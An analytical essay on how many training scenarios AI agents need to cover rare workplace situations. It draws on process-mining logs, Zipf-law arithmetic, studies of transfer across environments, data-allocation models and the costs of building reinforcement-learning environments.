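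Cases in an office may not be independent of each other. When a department is short-staffed, for example, employees may skip the same optional step on many claims in the same week.

In 2023, Kabierski and colleagues applied methods for counting unseen species to judge how representative an event log is. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) extends the approach to events that arrive continuously, where the analyst has to decide how long a stretch to examine at a time. It refers to public logs of traffic fines, hospital billing and sepsis cases, which outsiders can use to count variants. Fischer, Hofmann and colleagues also used process mining, the analysis of event logs, to study the tail in *On the composition of the long tail of business processes* (2021).

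### Why a variant is not a situation type

Even a precise value of s for variants could be far from the value that matters to a builder. Suppose an insurer processes every claim with one basic procedure and up to ten optional checks, always in the same order. Each check applies to a random fifth of claims, independently of the others. This simple process has 2^10, or 1,024, possible variants.

The most common variant, with no optional checks, accounts for 11% of claims. A builder who made scenarios for one variant at a time would need the 226 most common variants to reach 90% coverage. A log of 1,000 claims would contain about 257 variants, about 126 of them appearing only once. The Good-Turing method would estimate from this log that 13% of future claims will follow an unseen sequence. From the ratio of 126 to 257, a reader of the log would infer an endless list of variants with s of about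 2.

This is true of sequences, but each of the ten checks would appear about 200 times in the log. If the system can learn each check separately and decide when it applies, the log already contains all the data it needs, and the apparent tail comes from combining a few common steps in many ways. If the checks interact, so that a suspicious invoice calls for a different medical review, then some of the rare combinations are separate situation types. The builder cannot tell from the log alone which is the case.

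Process miners face a similar question when they turn a log into a general model of a process. *Automated Discovery of Process Models from Event Logs* (2017) gives three requirements for such a model. It should reproduce the sequences in the log or similar ones, generate sequences that are absent from the log but resemble those of the underlying process, and generate no others. The second requirement concerns the uncovered share, since the model must anticipate variants that nobody has recorded.

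The small log shows how difficult this can be. *Bootstrapping Generalization of Process Models Discovered From Event Data* builds a model in a few steps:

1. Remove the rarest third of the variants, which are abbbcf and addef.
2. Draw a point for each step that remains.
3. Draw an arrow between two points whenever one step directly follows the other in a remaining variant.
4. Add a start and an end.

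The model fits 60 of the 66 cases. The variant adeef has two e's in a row, so the model allows e to repeat any number of times. This is one reason it accepts infinitely many sequences absent from the log. But it rejects addef, since no remaining variant has a repeated d. If d and e both stand for requests for a missing document, a clerk would see no difference between repeating d and repeating e. If d is a payment, repeating it may be an error that needs a special response. Counting the situation types in these six variants therefore requires knowing what the letters mean.

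Variants can also be too broad. A claim for a burst pipe and one for storm damage may both go through "register, assess, pay", so they would count as the same variant even if the assessments require different expertise. An s calculated from variants can be too high or too low, because variants split some situations too finely and lump others together.

A record of how staff resolved each case would come closer to situation types, which are defined by the response they need. A help desk could code each ticket by the solution that worked, adding a new code when no existing one fitted. Tickets with different wording but the same solution would count as one type. After a year, it could publish the number of tickets, the number of codes and the number of codes used only once, which is enough for a first estimate of s and of the uncovered share. Repeating the calculation with broader and narrower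 codes would show how much the estimates depend on granularity.

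## Does training carry over to situations nobody built?

The growth laws for coverage and Novikov's model both assume that each scenario covers only its own situation type. The model leaves out carry-over between skills, and also interference, in which learning one skill makes a system worse at another. Novikov acknowledges that psychologists consider these effects decisive for how skills form, and suggests representing them by giving the set of situations a hierarchical structure.

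*Transfer* means that training on some types of situations leads to success on types that nobody built. How much work this saves the builder depends on the form the transfer takes.

### Wider reach, growing reach and recombination

If every scenario covers ten types instead of one, the builder needs a tenth as many scenarios for the same coverage, whatever the value of s. The exponent of the growth law doesn't change, so each further halving of the uncovered share multiplies the required number of scenarios by the same factor as before.

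Generalization can also reduce the failure rate by a constant factor. If a system succeeds in half of the cases whose types nobody built, its failure rate is half the uncovered share. The exponent again stays the same, but the builder has to halve the uncovered share one fewer time to reach a given failure rate. This reduces the number of scenarios needed most when the tail is heavy, because each halving then takes more scenarios.

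Under *growing reach*, each new scenario covers more types than the last because the system has more skills to connect it with. If n scenarios cover n² types, the tenth scenario adds 19 types and the hundredth adds 199. This doubles the exponent in the law for ordered building. If s = 1.5, halving the uncovered share then takes twice as many scenarios instead of 4 times as many, and if s = 1.1, it takes 32 times as many instead of 1,024.

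The table gives the number of scenarios needed to succeed in 90% of cases, with ordered building and an endless list of types.

| Assumption | s = 1.5 | s = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 59 | 5.7 billion |
| Each scenario covers ten types | 6 | 570 million |
| Half of the cases of unbuilt types succeed | 15 | 5.5 million |
| n scenarios cover n² types | 8 | 75,000 |

Training that carries over to more types of situation is hard to distinguish from a change in how finely situations are divided into types. If one skill turns out to handle ten types, the builder could equally say they were always one type.

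*Recombination* changes the problem more. Suppose every office request consists of one of 20 actions, in one of 20 programs, with one of 20 complications. That makes 8,000 types of request but only 60 skills. Twenty training scenarios could include each action, program and complication once. A system that could combine these freely would then handle all 8,000 types, even if most of them were extremely rare.

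A request fails if any one of its parts is unfamiliar, so a system that knows 90% of the actions, 90% of the programs and 90% of the complications, weighted by frequency, succeeds in only 73% of requests. The parts may also have a heavy tail. If a few complications are common and thousands are rare, the builder faces the same diminishing coverage with complications as with whole situations.

### What a model with rare rules predicts

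Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, worked out what happens when data have both a structure of combinations and a heavy tail. They generated strings of symbols from an artificial grammar. A label turns into a pair of hidden symbols, each of those turns into another pair, and so on until the last round produces the visible string. The generator picks one of several rules for replacing each symbol. In most rounds the rules are equally common, but in one round their frequencies follow a Zipf law.

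One of their tasks is classification, in which a neural network has to predict a string's label. A grammar with 25 symbols at each level, 25 rules per symbol and two rounds can generate 390,625 different strings of four symbols. If all the rules are equally common, the theory predicts that the network needs about 15,600 examples, or 4% of the possible strings. It can then classify strings it has never seen by recombining parts it has learned.

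The network learns which pairs of visible symbols have the same statistical relationship to the label. Those pairs come from the same hidden symbol, so the network can treat them alike. A rare pair's relationship to the label takes more training examples to distinguish from chance, so the number of examples needed to learn a rule is inversely proportional to the rule's frequency.

With Zipf frequencies in the last round, the error after P examples is approximately

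error ≈ g × (P / (v × m^(L−1)))^(−(s−1)/s)

Here v is the number of symbols per level, m the number of rules per symbol, L the number of rounds and g the number of visible groups the network must interpret. The exponent (s−1)/s is the same as for random collection and for Hutter's memorising program. In experiments with image-recognition networks, the measured errors closely followed the theory.

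However, the constant in front is much larger. In the small grammar, v × m^(L−1) is 625 and g is 2. With s = 2, the error is about 50/√P, compared with roughly 1/√P for the memorising program, so reaching the same error takes about 2,500 times as many examples. Part of this increase comes from having to discover the hidden structure. The rest comes from the first catch above, since one unfamiliar pair is enough to make the answer wrong.

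For classification, then, the model supports recombination of rules but gives no reason to expect a better exponent. A few rules cover a vast number of strings, so a builder who counted strings would be far too pessimistic. But Cagnetta and colleagues find that a network cannot deduce the rare rules from the common ones. The builder still has to collect the rare rules, and the relevant s is the exponent of the rules.

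The result is different for their other task, predicting the last symbol of a string from the ones before it. As the training set size P grows, the network learns to use symbols further back. In their main experiment, with 32 symbols and 8 rules per symbol, learning each further level of the hierarchy takes about 64 times as much data and reduces the remaining ambiguity to a quarter of what it was. The part of the loss that more data can remove therefore falls as P^(−1/3), whatever the value of s. The Zipf law affects only the details of the curve and the level at which it flattens out.

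The exponent changes because most of the improvement comes from using more distant context, not because training carries over to more situations. Rare rules take just as long to learn as before, but they no longer determine the slope. The tail is also very short, with only eight rules per symbol. Even if s = 2, the rarest rule applies about 1% of the time.

A language model's average loss could thus fall steadily while a builder learns little from it about rare situations. Completing an office request seems closer to the classification task, because one missing skill can ruin the result. This is a judgement about which simplified task fits better, and Cagnetta and colleagues note that natural data have more varied structures than their fixed tree.

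### Early tests in games

Reinforcement-learning researchers began to measure transfer systematically with computer games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates levels that vary in layout, appearance and starting positions. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard test. An agent practises on 200 levels in easy mode or 500 in hard mode, then plays levels drawn from the full range. Agents trained with leading methods did significantly worse on the new levels than on the practised ones in all 16 games.

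If every level were its own situation type and nothing transferred, practice would not help on new levels. The gap in performance between practised and new levels shows how much of the agent's skill fails to carry over. A researcher can also measure what each additional level contributes by changing the number of practice levels and keeping the test the same. Studies of language-model agents now use the same design with whole environments instead of levels.

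Procgen has no heavy tail, since no level is more common than another. *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that most simulated environments share this uniformity, which makes success in rare situations seem less valuable than it is. The paper introduces three environments in which some experiences are common and most are rare.

Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*, gave an agent a memory that keeps important rare experiences for longer and gives them extra weight. The agent beat a standard system called IMPALA on all three of their Zipfian tasks, whether they weighted cases by frequency, weighted them equally or scored only the rare ones. The method helps agents learn more from rare cases that appear in training, which addresses the problem Liu and Feng described for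 driving. The results don't show that an agent can handle rare cases it has never met.

### One simulated company and 13,000 puzzles

Experiments with language-model agents are closer to the office question. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*) trained a model in CoreCraft, a simulated online shop for computer parts. The model plays a customer-support agent with 23 tools for jobs such as searching orders and processing returns. The shop's data are realistically messy. For example, a search returns at most ten results, without a warning that there may be more.

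Mehta and colleagues split the tasks at random into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. The model, GLM 4.6, attempted each training task 16 times, and another language model graded the attempts against criteria written by experts. After one pass through the training tasks, the share of test tasks on which the model met every criterion rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, about 17 more tasks out of 150. The test tasks used the same shop and tools as the training tasks, so this gain shows transfer to new tasks in a familiar environment.

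The model also improved on benchmarks from outside the shop. On Toolathlon, which has 108 long tasks in 32 applications, it solved 25.6%, up from 18.8%. The tasks include managing computer servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with computer parts. The model became more consistent too, solving 19 tasks in all three of its attempts, up from 10.

Mehta and colleagues credit the diversity, realism and expert grading of their environment, but they did not train on a version that lacked any of these, so the cause is unknown. They also work for Surge AI, the company that made CoreCraft. The experiment used only one simulated company, so it cannot show what a second or a hundredth would add.

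Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, instead used CodeGym, a collection of about 13,000 small environments. A language model converted programming exercises into puzzles that an agent has to solve by calling tools. In one, the agent must find the number closest to a target in a sorted list, but can look up only one position at a time. Du and colleagues tested the trained models on 500 CodeGym environments kept out of training and on six outside benchmarks, which included customer service, household tasks in a text-based world, logic puzzles and general knowledge.

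The table compares the two studies. The last column gives the share of the original failures that training removed.

| Training | Test | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft | New tasks in the same shop | 25.4% | 36.8% | 15% |
| CoreCraft | Customer service for another retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% | 24% |
| CoreCraft | Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 8% |
| CodeGym, 32-billion-parameter model | New CodeGym environments | 30.1% | 81.0% | 73% |
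| CodeGym, 32-billion-parameter model | Average of six outside benchmarks | 42.3% | 49.6% | 13% |

The CodeGym rows show that testing on new cases from the same source can be misleading. The model learned to solve most puzzles of a kind that a program can generate endlessly, but it still failed most of the other tasks it had failed before training. Its gains on those other tasks were also uneven, at 14 points on the household tasks and about 1 point on general knowledge. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, gained only 2.8 points on average.

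A model can improve on new puzzles without improving on other tasks. Du and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate correct solutions instead of learning by trial and error. Its success on new CodeGym environments more than doubled, to 65.6%, but its average outside CodeGym fell slightly, from 42.3% to 41.3%. How well training on a scenario carries over therefore depends on the training method as well as the scenario.

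### Varying the number of environments

To see what added environments contribute, researchers have to train the same model on different numbers of them. In their survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) named diminishing returns from adding more varied environments as a key challenge.

*Agent-World* (2026) covers the widest range, from no training environments to 1,978. The average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the clearest gains between 10 and 500 environments and smaller gains after that. Half of the total improvement came from one test that requires searching the web, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The higher average may therefore reflect one newly learned skill more than broader ability.

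*EnvFactory* (2026) trained models on 50, 75 and 85 environments. Going from 75 to 85 brought a smaller gain than going from 50 to 75, but it also added only 10 environments instead of 25, so this is weak evidence of diminishing returns.

More environments can also mean more tasks and more training, and either could explain an improvement. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish *worlds*, such as separate software projects or apps with their own data, from variants of one world with different tools or forms of feedback. They held the number of environments at 64, kept the number of tasks and the amount of training fixed, and varied only how many worlds the environments came from. For software, they tested the agents on projects absent from training. For apps, each test task involved at least one app that was new to the agent.

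| Worlds × variants of each | Success on new software projects | Success on tasks with new apps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| 4 × 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% |

This is good evidence that variety in training improves success in unfamiliar places. Each doubling of the number of worlds helped less than the one before, with gains of 4.4, 2.8 and 0.9 points for software. The number of variants per world fell from 64 to 8 at the same time, which may explain some of the slowdown.

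He and colleagues also fit power laws to their results. The exponents, which describe how fast the negative logarithm of the success rate falls, are about 0.44 for worlds, 0.28 for variants, 0.24 to 0.27 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts at the same task. These values are doubtful. In a preliminary run on mathematics and programming, success rose from 28.1% with 64 environments to only 31.5% with 512, whereas the exponent of 0.41 fitted for that domain would imply more than 50%. He and colleagues stand by the order of the exponents but not their exact values, and the raw success rates are more reliable.

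Adding environments can even lower performance. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained image-based agents on increasing numbers of environments from a pool of 200, with a fixed total computing budget. Performance sometimes fell as the number of environments grew. Adding environments left less training for each one, which may explain part of the decline.

Interference between environments probably explains some of it too. Zhu and colleagues compared models trained on one environment each with a single model trained on all of them. The single model scored 1.3% lower on average when the tasks were presented as text, and 10.7% lower when the same tasks were presented as images. With images, the training updates from different environments also conflicted more strongly. The growth laws for coverage cannot describe this result, because they allow a new scenario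 to add little but never to make things worse.

These curves don't show whether transfer means wider reach or growing reach. On a graph with logarithmic scales, wider reach shifts the failure curve and growing reach makes it steeper. But we can't tell whether a curve is steeper without knowing its slope without transfer, which depends on the s of the situation types, and nobody has measured s for these tests. Extending the curves is also risky. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that in Craftax, a survival game, the best achievable performance for a given amount of computing did not follow a single power law throughout training. It argues against assuming that such laws exist for every environment.

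### Do common skills recombine?

*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) gives a clear example of one skill covering many situations. It trained language models to answer questions by searching a fictional world, so that they couldn't rely on remembered facts. It then tested them in two new fictional worlds that shared no facts with the training data, one the same size as the training world and one ten times as large. Accuracy and the number of searches followed the same pattern as in the training world. A builder who counted each fact as a separate type of situation would have expected the models to fail completely in both new worlds.

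The environments that Zhu and colleagues collected also seem to share many skills. They recorded agents in all 200 and had a language model break the recordings into abilities, such as locating a target. It found 72 core abilities, and a selection of 30 environments contained all of them. This doesn't prove that an agent trained on those 30 could combine the abilities in new ways. The number 72 also depends on how finely the language model divided the recordings, as any count of situation types does.

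He and colleagues came closer to testing recombination directly. They described each environment by four features, such as the kind of tools and the format of the feedback. The features have 4, 4, 3 and 8 options, which makes 384 combinations. With free recombination, training should stop improving once the agent has met every option. The results were:

| Training environments | What they include | Success on new cases |
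|---|---|---|
| 16 | Every option | 27.8% |
| 48 | Every pair of options | 31.6% |
| 256 | A broad sample of combinations | 34.5% |

An agent trained on the small set succeeds about four fifths as often as one trained on the large set, so it learns much of what it needs from the individual options. But the agent keeps improving with more training scenarios after it has seen every option, and even every pair. Apparently it has to learn some combinations directly, such as a suspicious invoice that calls for a different medical review.

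The results are consistent with many rare situations being harmless rearrangements of familiar parts and others needing a response of their own. Builders can't tell which are which from a log of past cases, but they might be able to from an agent's failures. If the agent handles each part of a request separately but fails when the parts occur together, that combination needs its own scenario.

### More tasks under the same rules

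Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that only training in environments with different rules prepares an agent for a change of rules. By an environment's rules, they mean what actions are available, what those actions do, what the agent can observe and what feedback it gets. A task is a goal within those rules. They argue that if developers only collect more attempts at the same tasks, or write more tasks under the same rules, their agents will be brittle.

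Suppose an assistant has practised thousands of refunds in a shop where pressing "refund" returns the money at once. At another company, the same button sends a request to a manager, who has to approve it before the money is returned. The assistant may tell the customer that the refund is complete before the manager approves it. Another thousand refund tasks in the first shop would not correct this, because pressing the button completes the refund in all of them.

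This position paper argues its case without an experiment to test it. Measurements by He and colleagues partly support its argument. When the agent had few environments to practise in, extra tasks brought almost no improvement. Changing only an environment's content, such as its starting conditions, also helped little.

Where He and colleagues could separate the effect of changed rules from that of new worlds, variants with different tools or feedback helped about as much as new tasks, and new worlds helped more. A second software project may have the same tools and feedback as the first, but its code and faults are different, and its programmers have different habits. An agent that has worked on only one project can mistake those habits for general facts. Which rules change may therefore matter less than whether the agent encounters an environment that somebody else organised.

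In programming, too, variety may matter more than the number of tasks. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic ones spread over four kinds of exercise. The smaller but more varied set led to better results on mathematics, which neither set was meant to teach. But the sets also differed in origin, so it's unclear which difference was responsible.

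### Two results on deployed models

Commercial models have improved far more than the models in these experiments. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

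Such a rise in 13 months makes it hard to argue that AI cannot learn varied office work, but it doesn't show how much added environments contributed. The models of 2025 and 2026 differ in many other ways, possibly including their size, their training text and how long they work on a problem. To attribute the rise to the environments, one would have to know how many each model trained on and keep everything else the same.

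The score could have risen from 2.5% to 41.3% without any transfer. With s = 1.1 and no transfer, a builder who covered the 120 or so most common types would reach 41% coverage, but reaching 90% would take billions of types. The early part of the curve looks similar under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, so we can't tell from the rise which assumptions are right. The score is also a share of the projects in the benchmark, and a given kind of project may be more or less common there than in the freelance market.

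In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. They built the set from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

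A close variant of a situation usually needs the same skill as the original, so it belongs to the same type. Failures on variants therefore suggest that a type can be partly covered, which the simple arithmetic doesn't account for. A builder who tests each type once would overestimate how reliably the system handles it.

But random errors could explain part of the drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time, even if no variant were harder than another. The exam also compares finished models whose training differed in unknown ways, so it can't show whether more environments would close the gap. And because its questions are easy for people, it is weak evidence about situations that are rare at work.

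An experiment could isolate the effect by training copies of one model on different numbers of environments, then repeatedly testing each copy on types of situations that nobody had built, sorted by how often they come up in real use. He et al. did the training step. None of the experiments on language-model agents sorted its test cases by frequency, so we don't know whether training carries over to rare situations as readily as to common ones.

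## Which scenarios are worth building?

When training on one type of situation may not transfer to others, a builder with a limited budget has to choose which types to cover and when to stop adding scenarios. Both decisions depend on how often each type comes up in use, but matching those frequencies in training is not always best.

### Dividing a fixed number of examples

Novikov considers a developer who has D training examples and knows how often each type will come up in use. The developer chooses what share of the training each type gets, and a program then draws the examples at random according to those shares. Let p_k be the frequency of type k in use and π_k its share of the training. At least one of the D examples belongs to type k with probability 1 − (1 − π_k)^D, so

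expected coverage = sum over all types of p_k × (1 − (1 − π_k)^D)

Novikov's Proposition 8 describes the shares that make this as large as possible. Every type that gets any training must have the same value of

p_k × (1 − π_k)^(D−1)

This is the chance that the next case in use belongs to type k and that D − 1 examples have all missed that type. It measures how much the developer gains by giving type k slightly more of the training. If the gain were larger for one type than for another, moving some training from the second to the first would raise coverage, so under the best split the gain is the same for every type that gets training. A type whose gain is below this common value even when its share is zero gets no training.

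Novikov's example has four types, with frequencies of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With two examples, the best plan gives 62.5% of the training to the most common type and 37.5% to the next. The gain is then 0.1875 for each. It is at most 0.15 for the third type and 0.05 for the fourth, so neither gets any training.

| Examples | Best shares for the four types | Coverage, copying the frequencies in use | Coverage, equal shares | Coverage, best shares |
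|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0, 0 | 57.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 42.7%, 34.8%, 22.5%, 0 | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.2% |
| 20 | 28.9%, 27.0%, 24.3%, 19.8% | 97.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

When there are few examples, the best plan favours common types even more than in proportion to their frequencies. As the number of examples grows, the plan approaches equal shares for all types, because the common ones have almost certainly appeared already and more examples of them add nothing. By Proposition 9, this happens whatever the frequencies in use. Novikov also points out that ignoring rare types when there are few examples contradicts the usual practice of including at least a few examples of everything.

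Novikov's result depends heavily on the random draw. It applies to developers who set a mixture and let a program draw from it, for example when they decide how much of a training corpus should come from books and how much from program code. A builder who could choose each scenario individually would cover 80% of cases with two scenarios and all of them with four.

For an endless Zipf list, Novikov's condition implies that the best mixture spreads D examples over roughly the D/s most common types and leaves out the rest. The uncovered share is then about s^s times the share that ordered building would leave uncovered with D scenarios, and it falls with the same exponent. The table shows the uncovered share after 1,000 examples.

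| Plan | s = 1.5 | s = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples, copying the frequencies in use | 9.4% | 60% |
| Random examples, best mixture | 4.4% | 53% |
| Ordered building | 2.4% | 47% |

Choosing the mixture well cuts the uncovered share by more than half when s = 1.5, but by only about an eighth when s = 1.1. When s = 1.1, most of the uncovered share comes from types too rare to be worth any of the 1,000 examples.

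### Costs, forgetting and harm

Rare types may cost more to build because fewer people know how to handle them. For this case, Novikov suggests limiting total cost instead of the number of examples. A builder who orders scenarios individually can rank the types by frequency divided by cost. If the third type in the example cost four times as much as the fourth, the fourth would rank above it, since 0.15/4 is less than 0.05.

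Novikov says that if a system can forget skills, rare types need regular repetition, so leaving them out is no longer best. This makes sense for long training runs, but it can't hold for every number of examples. If there is room for only two examples and forgetting is slight, an example of the rarest type would still displace a far more useful one.

Weighting types by harm as well as frequency can also change the plan. If failures on the rarest type did ten times as much harm as other failures, its weight would rise from 0.05 to 0.50, the same as the most common type's.

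### When to stop

If the budget isn't fixed, the builder can keep adding types until the next one is worth less than it costs. Let V be the value of handling every case and c the cost of building one type. With ordered building, the n-th type is worth V × C/n^s, so building stops when this equals c:

n = (V × C / c)^(1/s)

Suppose full coverage is worth $100 million and each type costs $2,000 to build. That is the top of the range Barber and Denain reported, $200 to $2,000 per task, though one of their interviewees called $20,000 possible but rare. The table gives the number of types worth building and the share of cases left uncovered.

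| Cost per type | s = 2 | s = 1.5 | s = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 550 types, 0.11% uncovered | 3,300 types, 1.3% | 17,800 types, 36% |
| $2,000 | 174 types, 0.35% | 715 types, 2.9% | 2,200 types, 44% |
| $20,000 | 55 types, 1.1% | 154 types, 6.2% | 270 types, 54% |

At $2,000 per type and s = 1.1, the builder spends about $4.4 million and leaves $44 million in value uncovered. Stopping there still makes sense because each missing type is worth less than the $2,000 it would cost to add. In general, the value left uncovered at the stopping point is about the amount spent divided by s − 1, so the two amounts are equal when s = 2, and the uncovered value is ten times the spending when s = 1.1. Under this rule, reaching 90% coverage with s = 1.1 would be worthwhile only if full coverage were worth about $1.1 quadrillion.

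If a type costs $2,000 to build and full coverage is worth $100 million, the type is worth building when it makes up more than one case in 50,000. The builder can apply this test without knowing the exponent s, which matters for forecasting how much will remain uncovered.

The value V depends on how many customers share the cost. If the imagined company with 45,000 requests a year saves $30 per automated request, a type that costs $2,000 to build has to come up about 67 times to pay for itself within a year. The company would build the 90 most common types and cover 68% of its requests. A vendor serving 100 such companies could build all 1,000 types, since even the rarest would save $18,000 a year in total. But this works only if the companies share the same rare types. For requests unique to one company, the vendor is in the same position as that company would be alone.

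The rule also assumes that the system fails every case of a type until someone builds a training scenario for that type. If the system already handles half of those cases through transfer from other scenarios, the new scenario is worth half as much, and the break-even frequency doubles to one case in 25,000. It therefore makes sense to stop building scenarios earlier when there is transfer.

### What a scenario really costs

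A task also needs an environment to run in. Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that a website replica costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, which is $1,500 per task when spread over 200 tasks. With $100 million at stake, the environment recovers that fixed cost only if the program it copies accounts for more than 0.3% of cases, even if the tasks inside it are free.

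Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive contracts cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A laboratory that wants sole use of a scenario therefore loses much of what it would save by sharing the cost with other laboratories.

Training on the task costs money too. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. They assume that a model makes 64 attempts at the task, each attempt produces 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and a million tokens cost $15. The attempt length was a forecast for the following year, and the token price was what one company charged its customers.

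Adding the $2,400 computing cost to a purchase price of $200 to $2,000 gives a total of $2,600 to $4,400. With s = 1.1, the builder would then stop at 1,100 to 1,700 types, leaving 45% to 47% of cases uncovered. Even if scenarios were free to buy, the builder would still leave about 45% uncovered because of the computing cost.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that developers should pay more for each task, because a poor one wastes expensive computing. Their company, Mechanize, sells carefully made environments, so it benefits if buyers agree. The argument is still sound, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget between making scenarios better and adding more types of scenario.

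A scenario's value also depends on whether the model can learn from it. The usual training method compares a model's successful and failed attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Scenarios for a common type of situation may therefore not be worth building until the model has learned something easier.

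虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that AI companies now calculate the return on the data they buy, test what happens when they leave some of it out, and blacklist suppliers of messy data. Such tests measure the value of a batch directly, without an estimate of s.

### Finding failures in deployment

Builders can avoid paying for types the system already handles by looking for its failures in real use. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes how the company, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, does this with a program called Meteor:

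1. Meteor searches driving recordings for failures, such as an obstacle that the car didn't detect.
2. It proposes a cause. In one example, the system gives too little weight to small, low objects that blend into the road.
3. It searches the recordings for other scenes that would confirm or contradict this explanation.
4. If the explanation holds up, it collects matching scenes for training.

A second program, Genario, then creates artificial versions of the failure with different objects, positions, lighting and weather. These give the system more practice, but many are the same type of situation. Changing rain to snow, for example, adds coverage only if the car has to respond differently.

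Failure mining can find types of situation that no designer has thought of, but only if they have occurred and something flagged the failure. If the car passes an unusual hazard safely by luck, the search may miss it. The size of the log also limits what the search can find. Mobileye receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, but under random collection with s = 1.1, a thousand times as many cases would reduce the uncovered share by only a little under half.

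Meteor also narrows the search by checking for a repeatable cause. Mobileye says the program does not pursue "black swan" events, which the company considers too unusual to train against. With s = 1.1, about 91% of the types in a log would have appeared only once, so for those types Meteor could not confirm an explanation from a second case. It would need to find a broader weakness shared by different types, as in the example of small, low objects. Mobileye gives no figures for how often Meteor finds such a weakness or how much the training reduces failures.

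Office software offers similar records. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn its users' activity into training tasks. According to 虎嗅网, a recording of a user's behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and one with the full sequence of operations for about 10,000 yuan. A recording shows what a person did, but a builder still has to recreate the program and write a reliable check for success before a model can practise on the case.

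### Generating environments in bulk

Programming tasks were among the first that developers could produce automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A program keeps changes that fix a clearly described problem and include tests. A language model works out how to install each project, and the pipeline then runs the tests. At least one test must fail before the fix, and all of them must pass after it.

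Only 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the candidates, pass the checks. If each candidate cost $5 to process, each usable task would cost about $105. That would still be cheap, but the checks also change which types of task remain. Because the pipeline requires tests, it discards problems that programmers fixed without writing any, however common those problems are at work.

The surviving tasks come from real projects, so they can include faults nobody would have thought to invent. Another method Kourabi and Patel describe uses programs to insert faults into working code, for example by removing a loop or swapping the branches of a condition. This produces more tasks per project, but the faults come from the method's rules or a language model's suggestions.

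Office programs are harder to copy because actions in them have lasting consequences. Cancelling a meeting, for instance, has to remove it from every participant's calendar. *Echoverse*, by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, describes a Microsoft system from July 2026 that builds such programs with AI agents. People write short descriptions of typical scenarios and tasks, and agents expand these into a specification and a working application with its own database. Other agents test and repair the application until at least 95% of the specified behaviour works. The system then generates tasks from the data in the application and repairs those that fail its checks, until at least 95% pass.

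Pandya and colleagues built 12 *worlds*. Each has an application or a set of screens, along with tasks and a way to check whether each task was completed. Ten copy software such as email, banking and health records. The other two each drill one skill, choosing dates or setting filters, on hundreds of different screens. A large model, GPT-5.4, produced 21,009 successful attempts at the tasks, and a much smaller 9-billion-parameter model learned to imitate those attempts.

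| Test | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 tests in the generated worlds | 36.5% | 67.1% | 48% |
| WebVoyager, tasks on live websites | 66.5% | 71.5% | 15% |
| Online-Mind2Web, tasks on live websites | 40.5% | 43.4% | 5% |

The gains on real websites are much smaller, partly because those tests mostly involve finding information, whereas the worlds teach actions that change data. When attempts in the same worlds rose from about 6,400 to 20,000, success on WebVoyager barely changed, from 54.8% to 55.6%, and success on Online-Mind2Web fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. (These runs used an ordinary connection, which websites block more often.) Adding worlds continued to improve the WebVoyager score. A builder with 12 worlds should therefore add a thirteenth before paying for more attempts in the first 12.

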